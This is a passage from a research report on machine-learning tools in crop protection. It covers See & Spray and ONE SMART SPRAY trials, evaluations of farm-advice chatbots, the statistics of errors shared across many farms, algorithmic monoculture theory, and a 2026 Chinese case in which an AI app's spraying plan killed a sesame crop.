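Camera-guided sprayers have had longer and more complete trials than disease apps. Most of the sprayer trials compare spot spraying with spraying the whole plot, as the farmer would otherwise do, and several also compare detection settings.

John Deere's See & Spray estimates the probability that each pixel of an image shows a weed, the crop or neither. According to *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*, the 2022 software's threshold for opening the nozzles was a weed probability of 0.4 at the highest sensitivity setting, 0.7 at medium and 0.9 at the lowest. The machine would therefore spray something with a weed probability of 0.8 at the highest and medium settings, but not at the lowest.

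Researchers in five US states marked weeds with stakes, added blue dye to the herbicide and checked each marked weed for dye after the sprayer had passed. They used data from 7,164 weeds in corn, cotton and soybeans to estimate the chance that the sprayer would hit a pigweed 2.5 cm tall and 2.5 cm wide growing between soybean rows.

| Setting | Chance of spraying the weed | Missed, out of 1,000 |
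|---|---|---|
| Highest | 91.1% | 89 |
| Medium | 73.3% | 267 |
| Lowest | 53.2% | 468 |

Larger weeds are easier to detect, and some species are easier than others. At the lowest setting, the sprayer hit 84% of morningglories of typical size but only 48% of pigweeds. Missing pigweeds is a problem because they include Palmer amaranth and waterhemp, which have evolved resistance to many herbicides.

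A second pass often comes too late for weeds the first one missed. Growers usually wait about 14 days between passes, and Palmer amaranth can grow up to 29 cm in a week. Glufosinate, one of the main herbicides in these trials, controls weeds poorly once they are taller than about 8 cm.

The hit rates are also partly due to luck, because See & Spray opens several wide-angle nozzles for each weed it detects and sometimes sprays undetected weeds nearby. A sprayer that opened one narrow nozzle at a time might save more herbicide but miss more weeds, even with the same detection model.

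Operators see only the names of the five settings, not the thresholds or the expected hit rates, and a software update can change the threshold behind a name. The paper suggests letting the operator enter a weed size and having the machine choose a threshold that gives at least a 90% chance of hitting a weed of that size. John Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for the study, and three of the authors work for Blue River, but the paper still calls for more transparency about the settings.

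### Herbicide saved and weeds left behind

*Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what the setting costs and saves. It reports the Arkansas trial from the first section, in which the researchers divided a soybean field at one research station into 18 plots. From 2022 to 2024 they sprayed six plots all over, six at the highest setting and six at the lowest, using the same herbicides on all 18. The costs below cover two passes and include the machine and John Deere's fee.

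| Result | Whole plot sprayed | Highest setting | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first pass | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Area sprayed, second pass | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Cost per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |
| Palmer amaranth at harvest, plants per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Increase in Palmer amaranth seedlings from soil samples, per square metre | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
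| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

At the highest setting, spot spraying cost $86 less per hectare than spraying the whole plot, and the differences in weeds were small enough to be due to chance. Moving to the lowest setting saved another $22 but left four times as many Palmer amaranth plants at harvest. Lovett puts the average cost of herbicide applied after the weeds emerge at $20 per acre, or about $49 per hectare, so one extra spray every other year would use up the additional saving.

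The higher yield at the lowest setting complicates this conclusion. At an illustrative price of $400 per tonne, the extra 260 kg per hectare is worth $104, about as much as the saving in application costs. Avent and colleagues find the gain hard to explain. They suggest that soybeans use energy to break down herbicide, but did not test this. *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* reports an average gain of two bushels per acre (for soybeans, about 135 kg per hectare) in research that John Deere sponsored in seven states. Trials of a competing sprayer in Kansas found no difference in yield.

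Weeds had also increased in the plots that the researchers sprayed all over, perhaps partly because seed spread from neighbouring plots. Palmer amaranth seed can travel more than five metres between seasons, and the plots were only 7.7 metres wide. If seed spread from the weediest plots to the cleaner ones, the lowest setting did more damage than the trial measured.

The spot sprayer missed some weeds and also left the ground it skipped with less protection against new ones, because it was applying a residual herbicide, which stays in the soil and stops weeds from emerging. By the second pass, plots sprayed at the lowest sensitivity setting had 4,310 weeds per hectare, not counting those missed in the first pass, compared with 989 at the highest setting and 840 with whole-plot spraying. Jason Norsworthy, who led the research, advises growers to use a high sensitivity setting in most situations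 and to spray residual herbicides over the whole field. Lovett notes that the more widely adopted version of the machine in Arkansas has a single tank, so following this advice takes an extra pass.

### Other fields and another sprayer

Research plots are small and fairly uniform, so trials on working farms are a useful check. In 2025, Penn State University researchers compared See & Spray's lowest setting with whole-strip spraying on strips in commercial soybean fields in central Pennsylvania, as Temple reports in *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns*. See & Spray treated only about 10% of the area. It hit 83% of the weeds, while whole-strip spraying hit 97%, so almost six times as many weeds escaped See & Spray. Few of the surviving weeds grew above the soybeans, but even those two to four inches tall were producing seed.

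The Pennsylvania Soybean Board paid for this work, and the team planned to repeat it with more farmers in 2026. One season cannot show whether the seed will cause trouble later, and Temple gives no yields for the two kinds of strip. The large saving also depended on a pre-emergence herbicide that had worked well. In data from about 75 other Pennsylvania fields, where farmers mostly used a medium setting, the savings were smaller. Small fields needed a larger share of their area sprayed because weeds are denser along the edges.

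Herbicide savings depend so much on weed density that a single figure is of little use to a grower. Science Societies describes trials in Nebraska in which one programme saved 94% of the herbicide in an early pass and 87% in a later one, with weed control comparable to whole-field spraying. The savings varied between years and were smaller in weedier fields. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2024) reports average savings of 28.4% to 62.4% in an earlier trial.

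The competing sprayer, ONE SMART SPRAY, comes from a joint venture between Bosch and BASF. *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control in midwestern U.S. corn* (Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on research plots of corn and soybeans in Kansas in 2022 and 2023 and in Illinois in 2023. BASF, corn growers and soybean growers funded the research. The sprayer has three settings, Efficacy, Balanced and Savings, and the manufacturer keeps their thresholds secret.

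The Savings setting did not reliably cost less than the Efficacy setting. In Illinois corn, herbicide cost $188 per hectare with whole-plot spraying, $129 at the Efficacy setting and $128 at the Savings setting. The Efficacy setting did not cost significantly more than whole-plot spraying or the Savings setting in any comparison. It also controlled weeds about as well as whole-plot spraying in all but one case, and Barnhart and colleagues recommend it. As in Arkansas, residual herbicide over the whole plot remained important. Spot spraying alone was the cheapest programme in Illinois corn, at $90 per hectare, but it left too many weeds in Kansas.

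ONE SMART SPRAY also handles some uncertainty sensibly. When corn leaves hid the ground between the rows from its cameras, the machine sprayed the whole width. This reduced the savings in corn, but a grower loses less from some unnecessary herbicide than from a strip of untreated weeds. The rule works only when the machine detects that its view is blocked, so it does not help when the software misidentifies a weed that is visible to the cameras.

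All these results apply to particular versions of the machines. The Arkansas researchers updated their software every year to match commercial sprayers, so their three seasons did not test one fixed model. In February, Leonida (2026) reported in *John Deere Unveils See & Spray Gen 2 for Precision Weed Control* that the second generation has lights for night work, higher speeds and a new camera position. It may well detect more weeds, but it needs new trials at the higher speeds and at night.

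### Pesticide advice from chatbots

Chatbots answer in sentences, so evaluators first have to decide what counts as an error. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated several language models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between the models. When evaluators check each fact separately, the results are less favorable.

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) comes from Digital Green, the organisation behind the chatbot Farmer.Chat. Experts corrected answers to real questions from farmers in Bihar, India, and the researchers split the corrected answers into single facts, such as a fertiliser dose or the day to apply it. GPT-4o Mini, a small and now dated model, gave 26.2% of the expected facts. After further training on such facts, it gave 50.3%.

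The F1 score, which also penalizes statements that the experts had not listed, rose only from 37.2% to 51.8%. Together, these figures imply that the share of the model's statements that matched the experts' facts fell from roughly 64% to 53%, though the exact values depend on how the researchers averaged the scores. The retrained model appears to have included more of what farmers needed, but also more statements that the experts had not confirmed. An unconfirmed statement can still be correct, so these scores do not measure how much of the advice was dangerous.

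Agronomists can still give high ratings to answers with such scores, because a sensible, clearly written answer can omit the interval between two sprays. Averages can also hide the most serious errors, since a wrong pesticide dose counts as one fact among many.

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tests pesticide advice in Bengali. The test draws on 284 official publications in Bangladesh and has 7,437 questions whose reference answers include a chemical. Software extracts the chemicals from a model's answer and compares them with those in the source. Models did badly when they answered without the source text. Even when the researchers supplied the correct text, between 4.05% and 7.00% of answers contained chemical information that it did not support. If those rates held in use, a service that answered 10,000 pesticide questions in a season would give 405 to 700 such answers.

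In an exploratory analysis, Reza and colleagues found that a model became less likely to refuse unsafe requests after they trained it further on their agricultural questions. A developer who measured only the accuracy of the model's answers would see an improvement and miss the drop in refusals.

Software that checks answers against a publication cannot establish whether a product is still legal. Registration changes over time and varies by country, so the correct treatment for the same pest can vary too. Singh and colleagues note that rice recommendations differ between Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and regulations are different. Their reviewers add locally approved products to the training answers and exclude any answer that recommends a banned pesticide. The training answers need updating whenever a regulator withdraws a product.

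Expert time is scarce, so developers increasingly use another language model as the grader. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), which describes a pest-advice system for Ghana, compared such a grader with human experts. The experts wanted changes to 19 recommendations, and the grader flagged 16 of them, with two false alarms. The grader's reported accuracy of 91.9% implies a sample of 62 recommendations, so the experts wanted to change nearly a third. Because only 19 recommendations needed changes, the grader's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 97%.

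The developers regard this as solid support for using the grader on a larger test of 1,240 simulated pest reports. One of the main measures in that test was the share of recommendations with complete, actionable advice, but such advice can still name the wrong pesticide. Real questions are also harder to interpret than simulated ones. Reza and colleagues collected 1,000 questions from farmers, including 300 in field interviews, and found them short, colloquial and often incomplete. Performance on such questions remained poor.

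These tests compare a chatbot's answers with ideal ones. To learn whether a chatbot improves on the advice farmers get now, researchers could put the same questions to extension workers and pesticide dealers, and have agronomists grade all the answers without knowing their source. A chatbot that gives an unsupported dose in 5% of its answers might compare well with a dealer who recommends whatever is in stock.

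### Randomised trials of digital advice

Better advice does not necessarily change what farmers do. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by lottery which farmers receive the advice, then compare their spraying, yields and income with those of the other farmers. The lottery matters because farmers who choose to install an app may already be wealthier or better informed than their neighbours.

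Most of the older trials tested text and voice messages containing human-written advice. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach summarised them in 2019 in *Realizing the potential of digital development*. On average, digital advice in sub-Saharan Africa and India raised yields by about 4% and the odds of adopting recommended inputs by 22%. A 4% gain in yield can easily justify a service that costs very little per farmer. It is also a realistic guide to what a chatbot or photo app might achieve, although a model that answers individual questions could do better than a standard message, or worse if its answers are wrong.

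Small effects require large trials. Suppose that yields vary between farms with a standard deviation of 40% of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40 / 4)² ≈ 1,570 farms

in each group. If they assign whole villages to keep neighbours from sharing the advice, they need more, since farms in the same village have similar soil and weather. With 20 farms per village and a correlation of 0.1 between their yields, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 4,550 per group. Measuring yields before the trial would reduce this somewhat.

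Pesticide use is often easier to study than yield, because advice can change it by much more than 4%. But less spraying is a benefit only if the crop stays healthy, and a tool that misses disease could do well in a trial that measures only spraying. One season is also too short to test performance in a rare outbreak, however many farms take part. An average gain of 4% could hide heavy losses for the few farmers who followed a wrong recommendation, so researchers should also report the worst outcomes.

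### What operators publish after launch

Once a tool is in use, its operator has far more data than any trial produces. But public announcements tend to give the number of users or the amount of product saved, and seldom an error rate.

John Deere reported that its customers used nearly 50% less non-residual herbicide with See & Spray in 2025. This figure is in line with the university trials, but it does not measure how many weeds the machines missed.

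Figures for public services have a similar limitation. India's agriculture ministry launched the National Pest Surveillance System in August 2024. Farmers and extension workers photograph a pest, and the system identifies it and suggests what to do. The ministry has reported that more than 10,000 extension workers use the system and that it covers 61 crops and over 400 pests. These figures measure the system's reach, not how often its identifications are correct. To measure accuracy for each pest, using 50 confirmed photographs for each of 400 pests, experts would have to check 20,000 pictures.

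Estimating an overall error rate takes much less work. If agronomists review a random sample of 500 answers from a chatbot and find errors in 5%, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. The sample has to be random, because complaints come mainly from farmers who noticed a problem. Digital Green already has much of what such an audit requires. Its reviewers have checked more than 25,000 question-and-answer pairs and agree on over 90% of quantitative recommendations such as doses. But they give priority to common questions, new topics and answers in which the model had little confidence, so their corrections do not directly give the service's error rate.

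Sprayer companies need people in the field to check for missed weeds, because a machine cannot record weeds it fails to detect. The blue dye from the university trials would work on commercial farms too. After the sprayer has passed, someone could walk a few randomly chosen strips and count the weeds without dye, separately for each species and setting. The company would have to repeat the count after every update, since updates can change both the detection model and the thresholds.

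## Why errors shared by many farms matter: theory and simulation

A sprayer company can change the detection model on all its machines with one update, and a disease app's developer can do the same on every phone. A tool can have the same average error rate whether a few farms get bad advice every season or most farms get it in the same season.

### How the number of wrong farms varies

Suppose that N farms use a tool and that each has a probability p of acting on wrong advice in a given season. Write 1 for a farm that errs and 0 for one that doesn't. This variable has a variance of p(1−p). The correlation ρ between two farms is 0 if an error on one makes an error on the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. Their covariance is ρp(1−p). The sum over all farms has N variances and N(N−1) covariances, and dividing by N to get the share of farms in error divides the variance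 by N²:

variance of the share = [N · p(1−p) + N(N−1) · ρp(1−p)] / N²

= p(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ] / N

With 10,000 farms and an error rate of 5%, the expected number of farms with errors is 500 however correlated the errors are, but the spread around that number depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the share in error | Equivalent number of independent farms |
|---|---|---|
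| 0 | 0.2 points | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 points | 99 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 points | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11.9 points | 3.3 |
| 1 | 21.8 points | 1 |

The last column is N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing two neighbours, but it makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if errors were independent. Adding farms hardly reduces the variance, which never falls below ρp(1−p).

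A standard deviation of 12 points around an average error rate of 5% implies many good seasons and a few very bad ones, since the rate can't be negative. If one season in 20 is bad, an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.3 fit an error rate of 57% in the bad season and 2.3% in the others. If one season in 50 is bad, they fit 89% and 3.3%. So the average error rate p and the correlation ρ don't determine how bad the worst season is.

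### When shared errors cost more

Suppose, as in the first section's example, that an error costs a one-hectare farm 400. If the size of each farm's loss does not depend on errors at other farms, the 10,000 farms lose an average of 200,000 per season, whether or not their errors are correlated. The variation between seasons still matters to an insurer or a bank, which would face losses of about 2.3 million in the season when 57% of the farms err.

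Correlation between errors also raises the average total loss if each error causes a larger loss when other farms err too. Suppose the loss per farm in error is 400 × (1 + 4S), where S is the share of such farms. The average total loss then depends on the average of S², which equals p² plus the variance of S. It is 240,000 with independent errors and 468,000 with a correlation of 0.3, although the same number of farms err on average.

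Shared errors can cause shortages. If dealers hold enough spare seed for 800 farms to replant, independent errors will practically never exhaust it. But if a shared error means 5,700 farms need to replant in the same season, 4,900 of them will go without seed. A shared false alarm could also use up pesticide that other growers need for a real outbreak.

Prices can also rise faster than losses. With a constant demand elasticity of −0.2, a 1% smaller harvest raises the price by about 5%, a 5% smaller harvest by 29%, and a 10% smaller harvest by 69%. Stocks and imports would reduce these increases, and growers who still had a crop to sell would gain at the buyers' expense.

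With contagious disease, shared errors can determine whether an outbreak dies out. Suppose a treated field infects no others and an untreated one infects three. If the tool misses 5% of infected fields, each infected field leads to an average of 0.15 new ones and the outbreak ends. If it misses 57%, each leads to 1.7, and the fifth round of spread infects about 15 fields for every one infected at the start. The outbreak grows once the tool misses more than a third of infected fields. Independent errors on thousands of farms would almost never reach that level.

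But contagion doesn't always make shared errors worse. *How growers make decisions impacts plant disease control* (Murray-Watson, Hamelin and Cunniffe, 2022) models cassava brown streak disease, a viral disease spread by whitefly and infected cuttings. With the model's default values, a field planted with clean cuttings has a 17% risk of infection by whitefly when a tenth of the fields are infected, 50% when half are, and 67% when nearly all are. Where the disease is already common, another missed field adds little to the risk for other fields. Shared errors are therefore likely to do the most harm where growers normally keep a disease under control.

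Murray-Watson and colleagues also found that growers who overestimate the risk of infection are less likely to pay for clean cuttings, because they expect to lose the crop anyway. A forecast used by every grower could therefore weaken disease control if it exaggerated the risk.

Advice can be right for every user and still harm their neighbours. *How the epidemiology of disease-resistant and disease-tolerant varieties affects grower behaviour* models a tomato virus. Tolerant varieties suffer fewer symptoms but can still pass on the virus, so more fields are infectious than with resistant varieties, and growers of unimproved varieties lose the most profit. An app that recommended tolerant varieties to everyone could do well in a trial that measured only its users' yields. Neighbours can also benefit from what other growers do. *Modelling the effectiveness of Integrated Pest Management strategies*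 (2025) models a wheat leaf disease and finds that fields using measures such as delayed sowing can raise yields for all growers, including those who rely on fungicide.

### Resistance, and weeds that cameras miss

If an advice tool recommends the same fungicide to every farm, a resistant strain has an advantage wherever it spreads. Suppose that one spore in a million is resistant, that each spray kills 80% of the susceptible spores, and that spores mix freely between farms. With one product on every field, each spray multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible spores by five, and resistant spores become the majority after nine sprays. With four equally effective products, each used on a quarter of the fields, the ratio for any one product doubles with each spray, so spores resistant to it take 20 sprays to become the majority.

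Uniform advice can also be the better policy. In the same simple model, four products last 36 sprays if every farm uses them one after another, but all four fail after 20 if they are used side by side. A shared tool could coordinate such a rotation, which is difficult for growers who choose separately. Uniform advice becomes dangerous when the tool keeps recommending whichever product worked best last year.

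For weeds, the evidence on resistance is indirect. Avent and colleagues argue that the lowest setting on See & Spray increases selection for herbicide resistance, because weed numbers grow each year and a larger population contains more of the rare resistant plants. They did not measure resistance, and they call for research that does. However, the spray does not select for resistance among the weeds it misses, so their seed could dilute the resistant genes. The risk is still serious, because one Palmer amaranth population in Arkansas already resists herbicides that attack seven sites in the plant.

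Cameras could also select for weeds that are hard to detect. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* describes weed mimicry, in which weeds evolve to resemble the crop and so escape hand weeding. If every sprayer used the same model, the same resemblance would let weeds escape spraying on every farm.

Such selection could favour weed species that are harder to detect. Avent and Norsworthy report in a University of Arkansas fact sheet that the sprayer missed yellow nutsedge most often, so the first change in a field might be a shift towards species like it. Small weeds are also harder to detect, so selection would favour plants that emerge late or stay small until the sprayer has passed.

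The Arkansas trial did not test whether weeds evolve to avoid detection by the camera, and its yearly software updates would have weakened selection for any one trait that helped them do so.

### Where the correlation comes from

Farms can share more than a model, and a second supplier doesn't help with everything they share.

| What the farms share | Example | Would a model from another supplier help? |
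|---|---|---|
| The model | An app misreads lesions on a new variety | Yes, if the other model makes different errors |
| Training data | Competing apps learn from the same public photographs | Only if they learn different things from them |
| Weather input | Several advice systems use the same faulty rainfall forecast | No |
| An update | A new release changes the spray thresholds overnight | Yes, unless it contains the same change |

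*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits each model's behaviour into a part shared with its own family, a part shared with every model in the same surroundings, and a part unique to that model. Using models from different families removes only the correlation that comes from the family.

For example, suppose that errors on two farms have a correlation of 0.3 if the farms use the same model. If they use different models, the correlation is still 0.1 because all the models depend on the same weather data. With k equally popular models, the average correlation among many farms is about 0.1 + 0.2/k. The standard deviation of the share of farms in error falls from 11.9 percentage points with one model to 9.7 with two and 8.4 with four, but it stays above 6.9 however many models there are.

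Shared training data is harder to classify. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often several models trained on one dataset all fail on the same case. Some failures depend on random choices during training, such as a network's starting values. If half of all starting values produce a network that recognises a given lesion, five networks with independently chosen starting values will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

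Other failures come from gaps in the data, which retraining can't fill. If a new variety makes up one in 1,000 plants, a random sample of 1,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none. Every model trained on that sample may then misread the variety, whoever built it. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1% takes about 4,600 photographs. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the required amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail together. Real collections are rarely random samples, so even a far larger dataset could lack a variety from a region the photographers didn't visit.

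### Language models that make the same mistakes

Advice from different companies' farm chatbots may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

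Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same cases. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even so, the same wrong answer from both models can be worse than two different ones, because it would lead many growers to buy the same unsuitable product.

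Shared errors also make the automatic grading used in some farm advice projects less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the grader.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ, but on general-knowledge questions. Ten copies of one small model had a correlation of 0.70, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the formula above. Increasing the number of copies from five to 40 did not improve accuracy. Different models had an average correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. In controlled comparisons, correlation rose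 sharply after preference optimisation, a training step that steers a model towards answers people prefer. The questions target popular misconceptions, which may have raised all these correlations.

Ross and colleagues tested whether more capable models behave more alike. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's response that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated among more capable models. Having the same supplier made no significant difference, but the test could easily have missed such an effect. The 21 pairs of models compared all come from the same seven models, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 separate observations would.

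They then ran simulated markets. When the information was accurate, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another version, every model received comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors then rose with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the level with random traders alone. Whether agreement among the models helped or harmed pricing depended on the accuracy of the information they shared.

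A faulty weather feed could play the same role on farms as those comments. But sprayers and leaf classifiers are not language models, and crops respond more slowly to advice than prices do to trades. Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether the pattern occurs outside finance. None of these experiments measured ρ across real farms, so the 0.3 used above is an illustration, not an estimate.

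### A better tool that leaves its users worse off

Shared tools can cause a loss even without a fault or an unusual season. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

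The theorem assumes two things. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm choosing second does better if the firm choosing first used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm does better to use, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people in total if both used their private rankings.

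The proof uses the point at which a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking is indifferent between that ranking and its own. If the two are equally accurate, the firm prefers its own, because an independent ranking is more useful than the rival's second choice. If the shared ranking is nearly perfect, the firm prefers that, so the point of indifference lies in between. At that point the firm does equally well with either ranking, and by the second condition it would do better if both firms used private rankings. If the shared ranking is then made very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers to share it, although both would still do better with private rankings.

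Suppose two growers each want to rent one of three fields, worth 2, 1 and 0. Each grower, using their own judgment, ranks the fields correctly half the time and in a random order otherwise. A shared yield map gives the correct ranking 53% of the time and a random order otherwise.

| Choice | Average value to a grower |
|---|---|
| Both use their own judgment | 1.271 |
| Both use the map | 1.265 |
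| Only this grower uses the map | 1.295 |
| Only the other grower uses the map | 1.262 |

Each grower gains by using the map whatever the other does, but when both use it, each ends up 0.5% worse off than if the map did not exist. This small loss disappears if the map is right more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss in a related model and also concludes that monoculture is "not that bad".

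The theorem also requires that the decision-makers compete for the same thing. It could apply to renting land or buying a scarce variety, but not to identifying a disease, because a correct diagnosis on one farm doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis on the next.

### How far the comparison with crop monoculture holds

Computer scientists took the term "monoculture" from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a crop that lacks genetic variety. Farms could have both kinds of monoculture at once, with the same algorithms irrigating, fertilising and inspecting large areas planted with one variety. A model error or a badly calibrated sensor could then lead to over-fertilisation across the whole area, and in the worst case to widespread crop failure. A few common platforms would also be a convenient target for attackers. In 2021, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Increased use of AI can create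 new sustainability risks* listed cascading failures among the dangers and pointed to farms' dependence on cloud storage.

This scenario is plausible, but it is not evidence of how often such failures happen. The risk also depends on what the farms share. Two models built with the same programming library can learn from different data and make different errors, although a security flaw in the library could expose both.

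*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a quick analogy with crops is not enough to condemn shared algorithms. Raghavan also coauthored the hiring theorem. The paper responds to critics of shared algorithms in general, mainly using the example of hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If every firm uses the same algorithm, different people may miss out, but about as many get jobs as before.

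That argument doesn't apply to crop disease, because a tool that misses one infected field doesn't become more likely to catch another. Nothing therefore limits the number of farms that can make the same error at once. Hedden and Raghavan accept that shared algorithms could exclude more people where opportunities are not exclusive, and they leave differently structured fields, such as medicine, to later work.

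Their other arguments fit farming better. Separate decision-makers also make correlated errors, as growers would if they all followed the same dealer's advice. A shared tool should therefore be compared with the correlation that existed before it, not with zero correlation. A problem may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. A shared system can also combine several models. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms chose better candidates when they all used the average of their estimates than when each used its own, and they did worst when they all used a single estimate.

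The objection they find most compelling is that a shared system may stop learning. They prove that if everyone picks the option with the best record so far, groups that keep separate records are more likely, in the long run, to produce enough information to identify the better of two options. Suppose a good fungicide does badly in its first few trials by chance. If all farms see the same records, they all drop it and nobody discovers the mistake, whereas with separate records some groups will probably keep using it. Farmers who ignore the advice add some variety in behaviour, and a little variety can be enough to prevent this problem.

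### Remedies for shared errors

A region could use several models by giving different models to different farms or by taking a vote of all the models for each farm. Suppose each of three models gives all its users the wrong yes-or-no advice in one season in 20, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Seasons with any failure | Seasons when every farm is wrong | Average share of farms in error |
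|---|---|---|---|
| One model on all farms | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Three models, each on a third of farms | 14% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Three models voting on every farm | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Voting produces far fewer errors on average, while dividing the farms among the models nearly eliminates seasons when every farm is wrong. A ministry worried about food supply might prefer to divide the farms, even though more seasons would then have some failure. Both advantages shrink if the models fail together. A weather feed that caused errors in all three models in one season in 50 would add about two percentage points to every figure in the table.

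Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly picked models. A second model that is much worse than the first may add more errors than it prevents. Begin and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which reduced the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Assigning roles is easy to try with a chatbot, but it can't supply facts missing from the model's training.

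Local retraining helped considerably in the vegetable tests described earlier, but versions retrained from one base model may still share its weaknesses, and retraining does not fix a faulty weather feed. It also gives the developer many versions to check, each with fewer users who might report a problem.

Staged updates limit how many farms a new fault can reach. Suppose a company sends a model update to 100 farms before the other 9,900 and stops if the model errs on ten or more of them. If the update has raised the error rate from 5% to 15%, this rule catches it about 94% of the time. It also stops about 3% of updates that leave the rate at 5%. The calculation assumes that someone checks all 100 farms and that errors on different farms are independent in that season. The pilot also has to last until errors become visible, which takes weeks for missed weeds, and it should cover several regions.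 If no outbreak occurs during the pilot, it will not expose a fault that appears only in outbreaks.

Check strips give farmers a comparison they otherwise never see. A grower told to spray leaves a narrow strip unsprayed, and a grower told not to spray treats one. In the first section's example, spraying after an alarm gains about 63 per hectare after costs, so leaving 1% of the field untreated costs about 0.63 per hectare on average. With a contagious disease or a resistant weed, an unsprayed strip could infect or seed the rest of the field, so it may be safer to compare spot spraying with a fully sprayed strip. One strip is weak evidence, because disease is patchy and an unsprayed strip may be healthy only because the crop around it was sprayed. Strips on hundreds of farms could expose a shared fault within a season and would also provide the trials that Hedden and Raghavan's learning system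 needs.

Operators could use records from such strips to estimate ρ on real farms. They would calculate the share of farms in error each season, then use the formula to work out ρ from how much that share varies between seasons. Ten years of records could easily contain no bad season, as with the droughts missing from yield data, and the estimate would then be far too low. Operators could learn sooner by running their models on archived images and weather from unusual years, if someone recorded what was really in the fields.

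## Recorded failures, single and shared

Records of machine learning failures in crop protection are scarce, and the most widely reported case involved one farmer and a chatbot. The better evidence on errors that affected a whole country at once comes from plant diseases and from an insurance model that did not use machine learning.

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in Chuzhou in eastern China, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. He sprayed the mixture it recommended on 150 mu (about 10 hectares). By his account, the seedlings were dying the next day.

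The Chinese outlet Litchi News first reported the case, and its report was republished on 1 August in 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). A reporter read Wu's chat log and found a plan from 10 July for spraying sesame from the air with two insecticides and two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen. Haloxyfop kills grasses, but fomesafen is used in soybeans to kill broadleaf weeds, and sesame is a broadleaf plant. A technician said that growers can use fomesafen in some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying the whole field kills the crop. According to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, Wu had mentioned a drone before the app produced the plan, so the conversation already included the detail that made fomesafen so dangerous.

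This makes fomesafen the likely cause, but the report mentions no laboratory test, no record of the doses Wu mixed and no unsprayed strip for comparison. The app also gave fomesafen as the cause when Wu questioned it afterwards, but a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is not independent evidence.

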